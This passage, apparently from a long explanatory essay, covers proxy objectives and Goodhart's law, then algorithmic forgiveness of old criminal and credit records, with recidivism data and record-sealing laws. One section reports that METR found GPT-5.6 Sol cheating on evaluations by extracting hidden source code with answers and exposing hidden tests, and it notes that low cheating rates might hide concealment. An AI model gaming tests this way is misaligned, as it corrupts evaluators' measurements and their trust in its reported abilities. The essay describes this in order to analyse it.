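These theorems describe where the process ends up. Predicting whether true utility will fall next month or in fifty years requires further assumptions about how the process gets there.

### Proxies that do no harm

Maximising an incomplete proxy sometimes also maximises true utility. In another of Neth's examples, true utility is x + 2y, the limit is x + y ≤ 5, and the proxy is y alone. If neither feature can fall below zero, the machine ends at (0, 5), where true utility is 10, the highest possible. It drives x to its minimum, but so would a machine that maximised true utility, because a unit of y is worth twice as much as a unit of x and uses the same amount of the limit. Minimal Balance fails here, since the best state has none of the omitted feature, x.

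An omitted value may also survive because sacrificing it gains nothing. The proof depends on every feature using resources that the machine could use elsewhere. Suppose that convictions more than ten years old do not predict unpaid rent. Maximising rent then gives a landlord no reason to refuse applicants with such convictions. But the proxy does not protect these applicants either. If a later model included even a slight association between old convictions and unpaid rent, those convictions would start to count against them.

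Neth points out that outside forces may also stop an optimiser without full control over the world from pushing the omitted features to their lowest levels. For example, a landlord in a town with few applicants might have to accept people her formula would otherwise exclude. He thinks it unwise to rely on this, since outside events could as easily make the proxy worse.

### Small errors in an otherwise good objective

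A designer might hope to catch a bad proxy by comparing it with people's values before the machine acts on it. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) worked out how accurate this test would have to be.

A proxy is called catastrophic if expected true value falls to its lowest possible level as the machine's power to optimise grows without limit. The definition requires this to happen whatever the initial probabilities of the states and whatever optimisation method the machine uses. A milder version requires only that true value ends at or below some chosen level, η.

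In the simplest setting, the world has N possible states, and people give each one a score between 0 and 1. The scores are not all equal. A proxy passes the test if its scores differ from people's in at most a fraction β of the states. If people give no state a perfect score, a catastrophic proxy can pass whenever β is at least 1/N, because a single wrong score is enough. Raising the score of the state people consider worst to 1 and leaving the others unchanged produces such a proxy. No other state scores 1, so a machine that maximises the proxy will choose the worst state.

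Their example is a railway junction where two trains approach and a machine controls two switches. If both trains turn, they crash.

| Setting of the switches | Value to people | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is right about three of the four settings. How much harm it does depends on how strongly the machine optimises. The Boltzmann optimiser, one method Cross and colleagues describe, multiplies the initial probability of each state by e^(kg), where g is the state's proxy score and k is the optimising power, then rescales the results to add up to one. If all four settings start out equally likely, the expected value to people starts at 0.5. It falls to 0.49 at k = 1, to 0.26 at k = 10, where the chance of a crash is 70 per cent, and to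 below 0.01 at k = 50.

The test has to be far stricter when there are more switches, because twenty two-position switches can be set in more than a million ways, and a wrong score for just one of those settings could be catastrophic. The outlook improves if people would regard several outcomes as perfect. A catastrophic proxy has to mark down every one of those outcomes as well as marking up the worst, because any perfect outcome that kept its score of 1 would tie for first place. If m of the N states are perfect and people's scores take at least three different values, the threshold rises from 1/N to (m + 1)/N. A value that many different outcomes would satisfy is therefore harder to lose through a few scoring mistakes than a value that only one outcome would satisfy.

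When Cross and colleagues let the world vary continuously, they found that for every test of this kind, some catastrophic proxy would pass, however small the permitted errors. This is because a proxy could match people's values almost everywhere and have a very narrow spike at the worst point.

They also considered a proxy that includes every feature but weighs them differently than people do. A restaurant's machine might have an objective that includes both meals served and customer satisfaction, as its owners' does, yet buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely. If people value any state on the Pareto frontier, where increasing one feature requires reducing another, at η or less, then some proxy of this kind leads to a state they value at η or less. Including a value in the objective therefore does not guarantee that any of it will remain.

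Cross and colleagues say that these results show only that a catastrophic proxy could pass the test, not how often training would produce one. The narrow spike is an unnatural shape, and they expect that the most natural proxies to pass a strict test would serve people well. Estimating the risk requires knowing how probable each proxy is. Machine learning seems more likely to produce simple functions, but any estimate based on simplicity depends on the choice of programming language, as Armstrong and Mindermann's did.

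If the machine in Neth's example maximised 3x + y, it would give beauty only a third of its proper weight. It would end at about (3.91, 2.32), worth 6.23, which is only 0.41 less than the best state. A proxy of this form would eliminate beauty only if it weighed happiness at least nineteen times too heavily. In this case, omitting a value does much more damage than including it with a moderately inaccurate weight. An institution that cannot agree on the right weight for second chances would therefore often do better to use a rough weight than to wait, although this does not work for sacred values.

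### Correlations that break under pressure

Designers usually choose a proxy because it has tracked what they want so far. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy in this way, as a measure that correlates with the true objective across the situations that arise under some ordinary way of behaving, called the base policy. The proxy is hackable if the behaviour that maximises it achieves less of the true objective than the base policy does.

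In one simulation, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic among human drivers. The true objective is to keep total commuting time low, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But the cars that maximised average speed blocked the on-ramps to the motorway, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while drivers on the ramps did not move at all. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp, so the data that made speed look like a good proxy contained almost no examples of this.

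The researchers then added a penalty for reaching situations that are rare under the base policy. The table gives scores on the true objective in four of their settings. Higher is better, and each score is the median of five training runs.

| Setting | Base policy | Proxy maximised | Proxy maximised with a penalty | True objective maximised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
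| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tried |

Maximising the proxies without a penalty did much worse than the base policy every time. Maximising them with the penalty did better than the base policy, and for traffic and insulin it achieved more than four-fifths of the possible improvement. The share was much smaller in the pandemic simulation, where the proxy left out the political damage from restrictions. These figures somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because they come from the type and strength of penalty that gave the best true score, and a designer who could observe that score would not need a proxy.

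Laidlaw and colleagues also proved how much a designer can count on. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true objective under the base policy, and measure gains over the base policy in standard deviations. Let χ² measure how far the new behaviour changes the mix of situations that arise. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

Suppose r = 0.8 and the proxy has improved by one standard deviation. If χ² = 1, the true objective has improved by at least half a standard deviation. If χ² = 4, the lower bound is −0.25 standard deviations, so a gain is no longer guaranteed. The formula does not apply to behaviour that leads to situations the base policy never reaches.

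This pattern was already known in language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton reported in 2023 that when they trained models to maximise a learned reward, true quality rose at first and then fell. Neth notes this result when comparing their curves with his own. Laidlaw and colleagues followed the same design in their language-model setting, using a large reward model to represent true quality and a smaller one as the proxy. Both studies therefore measure how far a model departs from the large reward model's judgement, which may itself differ from what people want.

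### GPT-5.6 Sol and its test scores

A test of an AI model is also a proxy, because evaluators care about what the model can do but can observe only its score. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, described its attempt to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

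METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting faults in the test environment or using forbidden strategies, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate work containing code that exposed the hidden tests.

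The estimate depends almost entirely on how one scores these attempts. If they count as failures, which is METR's usual rule, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. If they count as successes, it is more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, but removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. To judge whether the model was dangerous, it relied partly on other test results supplied by OpenAI and on the general trend in AI capabilities.

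This is a clear example of Goodhart's law, since the score stopped being a useful measure. It is weaker evidence of the proxy failure the theorems describe, because METR did not find that the model had become worse at real software work. The cause is uncertain. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* links such shortcuts to training that rewards results a computer can check. METR says the wording of its instructions may also affect how often a model cheats.

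Models also differ a great deal in how often they cheat. A benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, as IT Brew reported in October 2026, put the probability of cheating at 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 78 per cent for Grok. In December, Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reported different tests by the security company Gray Swan, with rates from 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Rates as low as 0.8 per cent suggest that training on measurable rewards does not always lead a model to game them. But a low rate might mean that the model hides its cheating better. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for people to notice, and said it could become more worried if later models appeared much better behaved.

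METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November 2026 and added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and found none of the designs useful. Judgement resembles an omitted feature because it is hard to score automatically, but the reported results show it lagging and do not show it declining. The theorems predict a decline only when improving the measured skill uses up something the unmeasured one needs.

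### What each remedy requires people to know

Since a fixed proxy eventually fails, one remedy is to keep changing it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of a feature as the true utility that a small amount of resources would add if spent on that feature. At (4, 2) in Neth's example, beauty is four times as sensitive as happiness, so the designer should switch the proxy from happiness (x) to beauty (y). She should stop at (3.32, 3.32), where the two sensitivities become equal. If she always puts the most sensitive features in the proxy, each short stretch of optimisation improves true utility.

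The guarantee holds only if the machine moves slowly compared with the time people take to react, lets them change its objective, and does not waste resources. Without the last condition, a machine could destroy a great deal of beauty for a tiny gain in happiness, and the only safe course would be to switch it off immediately. To be sure of reaching the best state, the designer must also constrain the machine to keep features outside the current proxy fixed. Neth's main objection is that the designer must be able to measure every feature and know how much each contributes to true utility, which would leave little need for a proxy.

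Using several proxies at once demands less. The charity could add tenants' complaints and length of tenancy to its scores for rent and repairs, and require an allocation to do well on all four. The machine then can't succeed by exploiting a fault in a single measure, and Neth notes that machine-learning researchers use this technique. But a sum of several proxies is itself a proxy, and the theorem applies to whatever all of them omit. If none of the four measures reflects second chances, adding the extra two does nothing to preserve second chances, so the designer still has to know at least what kind of thing is missing.

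Neth prefers to stop early, which he calls "chill optimization". People construct the best proxy they can, maximise it for a while, stop when things start getting worse, and look for a better proxy. They need to tell only whether true utility is rising or falling, not measure it. From (3, 3) in the example, someone who stopped at the right moment would finish with a true utility of 6.58, close to the best possible 6.64. The method does not guarantee an improvement, since true utility may fall from the first step, but it limits the loss.

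It can be difficult to tell even whether an unmeasured value is rising or falling. The effects of optimisation may take years to appear, and other events may be responsible for a decline. Robodebt ran for about five years before the government scrapped it, while its count of supposed overpayments continued to grow. An institution may also have legal or financial reasons to continue after it sees the harm. Where the optimiser is an AI system, people need to be able to switch it off. Neth considers ensuring this easier than constructing a perfect proxy, but still an unsolved problem.

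Cross and colleagues recommend machines that do not maximise, such as the quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantiliser ranks the available actions by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction q. Suppose a larger junction has 1,000 possible settings, and the proxy gives its highest score to one that causes a crash. A maximiser chooses that setting every time. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 picks from the best 100 and chooses the crash setting once in 100 times. However, when the proxy is right, the quantiliser misses the best setting 99 times in 100.

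Quantilising works when disastrous actions are rare among the available ones, and someone has to know that in advance to choose q. At the junction with only four settings, a quantiliser with q = 0.5 would cause a crash half the time. Quantilising also gives less protection when the proxy is wrong in the same direction everywhere. Suppose a quantiliser in Neth's example picks at random from the tenth of feasible states with the most happiness. Those states are worth about 5.0 on average, better than the maximiser's 4.25 but worse than staying at (3, 3).

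The penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues tested is a related form of restraint. To set its strength from their formula, a designer needs to know how closely the proxy and the true objective correlate, which requires some observations of the true objective. The penalty also discourages departures from ordinary behaviour, so its results depend on what that behaviour was. A charity that regularly houses people with old convictions could use the penalty to stop a rent-maximising system from abandoning them. If a landlord has refused all such applicants, the penalty would discourage the system from housing one.

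## Second chances: how a predictive system treats a person's past

An institution can refuse second chances even when its proxy is sound and its model makes no mistakes. In an invented example, a lender earns 10 on each repaid loan and loses 90 on each default. By the same calculation as the landlord's, it lends only to people whose risk of default is below 10 per cent. Applicants with an old default have an 11 per cent risk of defaulting again. If the lender accepted 100 of them, 89 would repay and earn it 890, while 11 would default and cost it 990. It would lose an average of 1 per loan, so it refuses them all.

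Forgiving these applicants would cost the lender little. A borrower with a 5 per cent risk earns the lender 5 on average, enough to cover the expected losses on five loans to people with an old default. But a lender whose objective counts only profits and losses has no reason to accept even a small loss.

### Why the lender cannot see that people have changed

Like the landlord, the lender never learns how the people it refuses would have behaved, so it cannot find out whether 11 per cent is still right. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the same gap in bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases him. Garg, Balachandar and Pierson list lending and medical testing as other examples.

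Suppose that the true risk of people with an old default falls to 8 per cent. Each loan to them would now earn 2 on average, but the lender makes no such loans, so its records do not change. When the lender wrongly thinks a group is safe, it lends, loses money and revises its estimate, but when it wrongly thinks a group is risky, it does not lend and so never receives the evidence that would correct the mistake.

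An average can also hide people who have changed. Perhaps half of the refused applicants now have a 4 per cent risk and the other half have an 18 per cent risk, which still averages 11. A loan to someone in the safer half would earn 6, while one to someone in the riskier half would lose 8. Steady work or ten years of paid rent might distinguish the two halves, but the lender can't learn whether they do because it has no recent repayment records for people with old defaults.

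De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that the standard methods of adjusting for a biased sample often fail here, even when the data include everything the decision-maker knew. These methods typically give extra weight to accepted applicants who resemble the refused ones, but a lender that has refused everyone with an old default has no such applicants in its data.

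Inconsistency between loan officers used to supply some of the missing evidence. If one officer was more lenient than another, her borrowers showed how some of the people her colleague refused might have behaved. A single cut-off for everyone removes this evidence, so the lender would have to experiment deliberately. It could lend to 1,000 randomly chosen applicants with old defaults, at an expected cost of 1,000. If the results showed how to recognise the safer half, the lender could accept about 500 of the next 1,000 such applicants and earn 6 from each, or 3,000 in total. A lender that cared only about profit might therefore run the experiment. But if it showed that everyone in the group had an 11 per cent risk of defaulting, the lender would go back to refusing them all.

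### Hegel, Arendt and the unforgiving record

Fenwick and colleagues are concerned with people whose records are accurate and whom an institution has processed fairly. They use the phrase "eternal data present" to describe how digital records keep influencing decisions long after the events they describe. Storage costs almost nothing, copies do not degrade, and a search brings up an old entry as easily as a new one.

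Their argument depends on distinguishing a true record from a justified judgement about the present. If someone wrote something in 2008, it will always be true that she wrote it, but each year the record becomes weaker evidence of what she believes now. The same applies to a conviction or a default. A profile built from a long history may even become less accurate about who someone is now as it becomes more accurate about who she was.

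They take their account of what is wrong with such judgements from two philosophers. In the *Phenomenology of Spirit*, G. W. F. Hegel describes a wrongdoer who confesses to someone who judges him. By confessing, the wrongdoer accepts that the deed was his and invites the judge to admit that the two of them are alike. The judge refuses and keeps his distance, which Hegel calls the "hard heart". Hegel considers the judge a hypocrite, since judging is also a deed and comes from a particular and partial standpoint. The two are reconciled only when the judge gives up his claim to purity, which amounts to a confession of his own. The wrongdoer remains responsible for what he did, but the deed no longer counts as the whole truth about him.

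Hannah Arendt argues in *The Human Condition* (1958) that without forgiveness, people would remain bound for ever to the consequences of a single act, because nobody can undo an action or control how far its effects spread. Vengeance does not free them, because each act of revenge reacts to the last one and provokes another. Forgiveness allows something new to begin because the original wrong does not dictate it. Punishment can also bring a wrong to an end, so Arendt regards it as an alternative to forgiveness, not its opposite. She thinks some offences can be neither punished nor forgiven.

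Fenwick and colleagues argue that predictive systems can combine the two dangers. Officials may read "this person's probability of reoffending is above the threshold" as "this is a dangerous person", which repeats the hard-hearted judge's mistake. The score then affects bail, parole, jobs and housing, so the deed keeps determining what happens to the person, as Arendt feared. Closer supervision may also add entries to the person's record, which raise the next score. Fenwick and colleagues call such a system a "technological hard heart", but say this is a metaphor, since algorithms have no moral attitudes.

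The loan example fits Arendt's half of the argument better than Hegel's. The lender may think no worse of the people it refuses, or may never think about them at all, but an old default still determines whether they can borrow. A confession could not change that, because the model has no input for one.

Fenwick and colleagues argue that forgiveness has a place in institutions as well as between people, since the law already contains many ways of giving up a justified grievance. They cite the legal scholar Martha Minow, who lists pardons, amnesties, bankruptcy and the discretion of police and prosecutors among them. They also argue that the main theories of punishment already require punishment to end. Under a retributive theory, an offender deserves a certain amount of punishment, and a record that keeps her from getting jobs after she has served her sentence exceeds that amount. Under a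 rehabilitative theory, the aim is for her to change, which is pointless if no institution will take notice when she does.

This reply shows that institutions can limit the effects of a wrong, but it does not show that they forgive in Hegel's or Arendt's sense. For Arendt, people forgive what someone did for the sake of who did it. A rule that ignores every default after ten years applies to all borrowers, whoever they are and whether or not they regret anything. Fenwick and colleagues concede that none of these legal practices is identical to forgiveness. Their argument depends only on the weaker claim that a wrong should not justify unlimited disadvantages, which people can accept without accepting either philosopher's account.

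### Four proposed rights

Fenwick and colleagues propose a general principle, a "right to remain unfinished", under which no record, profile or computer model would have final authority over who a person is or may become. Four specific rights would put it into practice.

- **Limits on the weight of older records.** The influence of a record would normally decline with time, at a rate that depends on the offence and on the decision. An institution that still wanted to rely on an old record would have to justify doing so.
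- **Re-evaluation.** A person could accept that her record is accurate and still contest what it means now, using evidence such as employment, education or treatment. She would be entitled to a fresh assessment but not to a favourable one.
- **Reassessment of inferences.** A label such as "high risk" would lapse after a fixed period unless someone recalculated it with her later conduct in view. This would also apply when another model had used the label as an input.
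- **Time limits on use.** After a certain period, institutions could not use a record in specified kinds of decision, although they could keep it in an archive for research, accountability or the interests of victims.

The rights would cost the lender different amounts. Re-evaluation and reassessment would mostly improve its predictions by helping it separate applicants with a 4 per cent risk from those with an 18 per cent risk. Reducing the weight of a record also improves predictions, as long as the weight falls no faster than the record's predictive value. A time limit can cost the lender money. If people with a ten-year-old default still had an 11 per cent risk, the lender would lose 1 on each loan to them.

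How often a time limit would require such a sacrifice depends on how quickly old records stop being useful for prediction. Fenwick and colleagues do not estimate this, and they think no single formula could set the right period for every offence. Criminologists have measured how quickly this happens for records of arrests and convictions.

### How quickly the risk of rearrest falls

In *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks*, Blumstein and Nakamura (2009) obtained the records of more than 88,000 people whose first adult arrest was in New York State in 1980. They focused on those who were 16, 18 or 20 at the time, with 27 years of follow-up. For each year they calculated the hazard of rearrest, the share of people arrested that year among those who had not yet been rearrested. They counted new arrests for any offence except driving under the influence.

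For people who had not been rearrested, the yearly chance of a new arrest fell steeply over time. Blumstein and Nakamura first measured how long it took to fall to the arrest rate of everyone of the same age in the state. For people first arrested for robbery, this took 8.5 years if they were 16 at the time and 4.4 years if they were 20. For burglary the figures were 4.9 and 3.2 years, and for aggravated assault 4.9 and 3.3. When the two rates met, the chance of arrest in a year was about 10 per cent.

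The general population is a lenient standard because it includes people who offend regularly. An employer is more likely to compare an applicant who has a record with one who doesn't. Fewer than 3 per cent of 16-year-olds with no previous arrest were arrested that year, and the rate was lower at later ages. For people with a record, the risk of a new arrest approached this group's rate but was still slightly above it after 20 years, so someone has to decide how much extra risk is acceptable. If an employer accepts an extra five percentage points, people first arrested at 18 would have to wait 4.8 years after a property offence and 8.0 years after a violent one.

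These people were all arrested in one state in one year. *Extension of Current Estimates of Redemption Times* (Blumstein and Nakamura, 2012) therefore repeated the work with people first arrested in New York in 1985 and 1990, and with records from Florida and Illinois. The table gives the range of results.

| First offence | Years until yearly rearrest risk falls to 10% | Years until it falls to 3% |
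|---|---|---|
| Violent | 4–7 | 11–15 |
| Drugs | 4 | 10–14 |
| Property | 3–4 | 8–11 |

The estimates for violent and property offences differed by only about two years on average between states. Moving from the looser threshold to the stricter one adds far more than that, and no study of risk can determine which threshold is right. DeWitt et al. make this point in *Redeemed Compared to Whom?* about employers, who must first decide how much risk is reasonable and whom to compare an applicant with. The lender based its 10 per cent cut-off on its own profits and losses, and a different lender would have chosen a different cut-off.

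Rearrest is also only a proxy for reoffending, since police miss many offences and sometimes arrest people who have done nothing. The New York records do not show arrests in other states, so the 2009 waiting times are too short. Blumstein and Nakamura cite a study of released prisoners in which 7.6 per cent were rearrested outside the state. Many first arrests never lead to a conviction, which also affects the estimates. In the 2012 figures for people first arrested for violence at 19 or 20, the rearrest risk took an average of 5.7 years to fall to 10 per cent among those convicted, compared with 4.1 years among everyone arrested.

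Arrest figures can mislead employers about race as well. Black people in the New York data were more than four times as likely as white people to have been arrested. Among people already arrested once, black people were at first only about twice as likely to be arrested again, and after about 15 years without an arrest there was hardly any difference. An employer who judged old records by overall arrest rates would greatly exaggerate the difference in risk between a black applicant and a white one.

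### Reconviction and the reset principle

Bushway, Vegetabile and colleagues (2022) at RAND, an American policy research organisation, used convictions instead. In *Providing Another Chance*, they built a model from North Carolina data on more than a million people. They propose a "reset principle", which requires a model to estimate someone's risk at the time of the background check. Criminal justice models usually estimate it at the time of the last conviction or release from prison, so they leave out whatever the person has done since.

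How dangerous people with criminal records appear depends greatly on whether a study starts from their first conviction or from their release from prison. According to RAND's *Resetting the Record* (2024), about 75 per cent of people with a first conviction in North Carolina had no second one within ten years. The federal Bureau of Justice Statistics, however, has found that most people released from prison in a given year are later convicted again. Both findings can be true because someone who goes to prison five times can appear in five yearly groups of released prisoners, whereas someone who goes once appears in only one. As the Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *A radical new approach to measuring recidivism risk* explains, employers who rely on the federal method tend to overstate the risk of an applicant who has lived in the community for years without incident.

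RAND's *Having Trouble Finding Good Workers?* (2026) gives newer figures. In one group of five states, 80 per cent of people with a criminal record did not reoffend within a decade, and in two states with higher reoffending rates 66 per cent did not. These figures miss any offences that the authorities did not record. For someone first convicted of a misdemeanour at 22, the yearly chance of another conviction was 3 per cent after one year, 2 per cent after five and 1.6 per cent after eight. RAND compares the last figure with a 20-year-old's chance of a first conviction, which is about 2 per cent. The comparison is fair for an employer choosing between those two applicants, but the older one's risk is lower partly because people offend less as they age, and a 30-year-old without a record might be a lower risk than either.

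In a Dutch study, *Predictive Value of Criminal Background Checks*, Bushway, Nieuwbeerta and Blokland (2011) examined how long it takes before people with a conviction are no more likely to offend than people without one. Young people with a first conviction needed about ten years. The period was considerably shorter for people who were older when convicted.

A group's average risk of reconviction can fall over time even if no individual in it changes. Suppose 100 people leave court, 50 with a constant 20 per cent chance of reconviction each year and 50 with a constant 2 per cent chance. The average risk is 11 per cent at first. After ten years, about 5 of the first 50 and 41 of the others still have no new conviction, and the average risk among these 46 people is about 4 per cent. The average falls because most of the higher-risk people have been reconvicted and are no longer in the group.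 *Statement of Shawn D. Bushway* allows for this possibility, noting that time since conviction may be a good signal of low risk without being a cause of it.

An employer does not need to know which explanation is correct, since an applicant with ten clear years is a low risk either way. The explanation matters more for the argument about forgiveness. Some people with long clear periods have presumably changed, as Hegel's wrongdoer did. Others were never likely to offend again, so the label "high risk" described them poorly from the beginning. Both groups have a good claim to lose the label, but the second group's claim is based on accuracy rather than mercy.

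For many old records, then, a prediction that properly accounted for the passage of time would lead to most of the same decisions as forgiveness. Even an employer who cares only about risk cannot justify a permanent ban on everyone with a conviction. Prediction and forgiveness can still lead to different decisions while a record predicts something, and over the small excess risk that may never quite disappear.

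### Who bears the remaining risk

People who give someone a second chance are often not the ones who will suffer if that person fails again. The lender risks its own money, though it may recover some of its losses by charging other borrowers more. An agency that sends carers into people's homes is risking its clients' safety. Fenwick and colleagues accept that victims and the public may have legitimate interests in keeping serious criminal histories, and they warn against using appeals to forgiveness to silence victims of repeated abuse.

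Giving people a second chance can carry a large risk. *Who Gets a Second Chance?* examined a 2011 reform in North Carolina that reduced prison punishments for people who broke the technical rules of probation, for example by not paying fees. It estimated that 40 per cent of the rule breakers would go on to commit crimes if the courts spared them harsh punishment. The victims of those crimes would have had no say in the courts' decision. On the same estimate, the other 60 per cent would not have committed a crime, so a rule that imprisons everyone punishes them for what others would have done. The study covered people still serving sentences, so its figures are weak evidence about someone whose conviction is fifteen years old.

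Some records also stay relevant to particular decisions for longer than others. Fenwick and colleagues would let institutions use information for longer when it protects vulnerable people. In their 2012 report, Blumstein and Nakamura likewise caution that the high risk in the first years matters for jobs with children and the elderly, though they reject permanent exclusions. They found that people with a violent first offence were more likely than others to have a violent second one, and that this link weakened with time. RAND's 2024 brief puts less weight on the type of crime, arguing that it adds little once an employer knows an applicant's age, number of convictions and time since the last one. The two reports disagree partly because they measured different things. The type of a past offence can be related to future offending and still add little to a prediction that already uses three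 better predictors. But an employer filling a post where a single assault would be disastrous might reasonably care about that small improvement.

Another objection is that Fenwick and colleagues blame software for a human failing. They accept that a designer can make a program disregard an old record, while nobody can make a judge forget one. The experiments they cite strengthen the objection. People, including judges, chose punishments according to how outrageous an act seemed, and kept to them even when told that the punishment would leave people less safe. Outrage of that kind doesn't help anyone decide when a punishment should end.

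However, human judgements can soften without anyone planning it, because people forget, lose interest in old wrongs and get to know the person who committed them. A program revises its judgements only if its designer has provided for that. The objection therefore shows that algorithms are not unforgiving by nature, but it does not stop the lender's refusals, because somebody still has to choose when a record expires and accept the losses. Whether removing a record helps the people it describes is a separate question, and so is whether officials should be able to grant mercy case by case.

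### Where forgiveness lowers the risk itself

The lender's decision may itself change the applicant's risk, so far treated as fixed. Suppose a loan would let an applicant repair the van she needs for work, reducing her risk of default from 11 to 9 per cent. Lending to her would then earn the lender 1 on average instead of losing 1, so forgiveness would serve the lender's own objective. A model that treated her risk as fixed at 11 per cent would not account for this gain.

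Some evidence of such an effect comes from employment. *Evaluating the Impact of “Old” Criminal Conviction Decision Guidelines* cites work by Denver, Siwach and Bushway, who studied people with criminal records whom employers had hired subject to a background check. Passing the check reduced reoffending among some of them. The finding does not extend to everyone with a record, but it supports Fenwick and colleagues' argument that a refusal can help bring about the predicted risk.

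Existing estimates of risk may already include this harm. In his statement, Bushway cautions that researchers measure reoffending where having a record already disadvantages people. If refusals by employers and landlords push some people back into crime, their new offences raise the estimated risk for everyone with a record. The measured risk would then be higher than it would be in a society that gave more second chances, though nobody knows by how much.

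Studies disagree about whether leniency reduces crime. Laufer (2019), in *Compounding Injustice*, an undergraduate thesis, used court records from Philadelphia and found signs that imprisonment made later convictions more likely, even after he allowed for known risk factors. He argues that disadvantage can therefore build up over repeated risk assessments, since each sentence raises the score that influences the next one. Rose and Shem-Tov (2021), in *How Does Incarceration Affect Reoffending?*, found the opposite in North Carolina. They compared people just on either side of dividing lines in the state's sentencing guidelines, who were likely to be similar in other respects. A year in prison reduced the chance of returning to prison by 44 per cent within three years of sentencing, 29 per cent within five years and 21 per cent within eight.

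Rose and Shem-Tov's design is stronger, because Laufer could control only for differences that appeared in the court records. But Rose and Shem-Tov's figures count from the date of sentencing, so they include time when people were locked up and had little opportunity to offend outside. Neither study tested what happens when someone who has finished a sentence gets a job or a flat, which is the decision most background checks concern.

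When hiring someone with a conviction prevents a crime, the benefit goes mostly to strangers, while the employer carries the risk of a bad hire. A profit-seeking employer will therefore give fewer second chances than would be best for everyone. RAND's 2024 brief suggests that governments share the cost through wage subsidies or insurance. RAND's *Incentivizing Employers to Hire Ex-Offenders* found that 43% of employers would consider someone with one nonviolent felony conviction for an entry-level job if a staffing agency offered a discount on its fee. Doubling the discount raised this to 60%, and guaranteeing a replacement worker raised it to 73%. Employers may not hire every applicant they would consider, but the guarantee made them more willing without hiding anything about the applicant's past.

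## What happens when old records are removed from decisions

The replacement guarantee in RAND's survey left the conviction visible and shared the risk of hiring. Many laws hide the record instead. Suppose 100 people apply to the lender in the earlier example. Twenty have an old default and an 11 per cent risk of defaulting again, while the other 80 have a 6 per cent risk. A loan earns 10 − 100p on average, where p is the borrower's probability of default. If the lender can see the old defaults, it approves only the 80 and earns an average of 4 per loan, or 320 in total. If a law hides the defaults, the lender cannot tell the applicants apart. Their pooled risk is 7 per cent, below the lender's 10 per cent cut-off, so it approves all 100 and earns an average of 3 per loan, or 300 in total.

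Twenty people have received a second chance at a total cost of 20. The lender may absorb that cost or raise its charges. To recover it from the 93 borrowers who repay, most of whom have no old default, the lender would have to charge each about 0.22 more.

The outcome depends on how strongly the hidden record predicts future default. If people with old defaults had a 30 per cent risk, the pooled risk would be 10.8 per cent and the lender would refuse everyone. The 20 would be no better off, and the 80 would lose loans they could get before. Hiding defaults may also make borrowers less careful to avoid them. If this raised the risk of the 80 from 6 to 6.5 per cent, the lender's profit in the original example would fall to 260.

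### Deleting, sealing, barring and discounting

Deleting a record removes it from the database that held it, while sealing a record limits who can see it. Pennsylvania's Clean Slate Law of 2018, for example, hides sealed records from most employers, landlords and schools but lets police and judges consult them (Agan, Garin and colleagues, 2024, *Can you Erase the Mark of a Criminal Record?*). Other laws leave the record in place and restrict when or how people may use it. "Ban the box" rules, named after the tick-box for convictions on application forms, stop employers from asking about convictions until later in the hiring process. A decision-maker can also keep using a record but give it less weight as it ages, as Fenwick and colleagues propose.

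The Fair Credit Reporting Act forbids credit bureaus and background-check companies from reporting certain old items, but it does not forbid anyone from acting on them. Musto (2004), in *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, points out that a card issuer involved in a customer's bankruptcy could apparently still refuse her twelve years later on the basis of its own files. He adds that this gives issuers a reason to merge, since a larger company has more files. An employer that searches court records itself is also outside the Act, though this seems to be uncommon. In a survey by Agan and colleagues, only 9 per cent of hiring professionals familiar with their firm's criminal background checks said the firm did them in-house.

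Whether a bureau deletes old records or seals them affects what a learning system can find out later. If the bureau deletes old defaults, the lender begins lending to people who have them but doesn't know which of its borrowers they are, so it still can't learn whether people with old defaults have become safer. If the records are sealed in an archive instead, a researcher with access could find out by matching the old defaults to the new repayments.

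Deleting a bankruptcy record may also make little difference if a model has many other inputs. Someone who went years without a credit card after going bankrupt will have a gap in her account history, and a model fitted to enough borrowers could associate such gaps with higher risk. It would then lower her score for the bankruptcy without having any record of it.

### Expungement by application in Michigan

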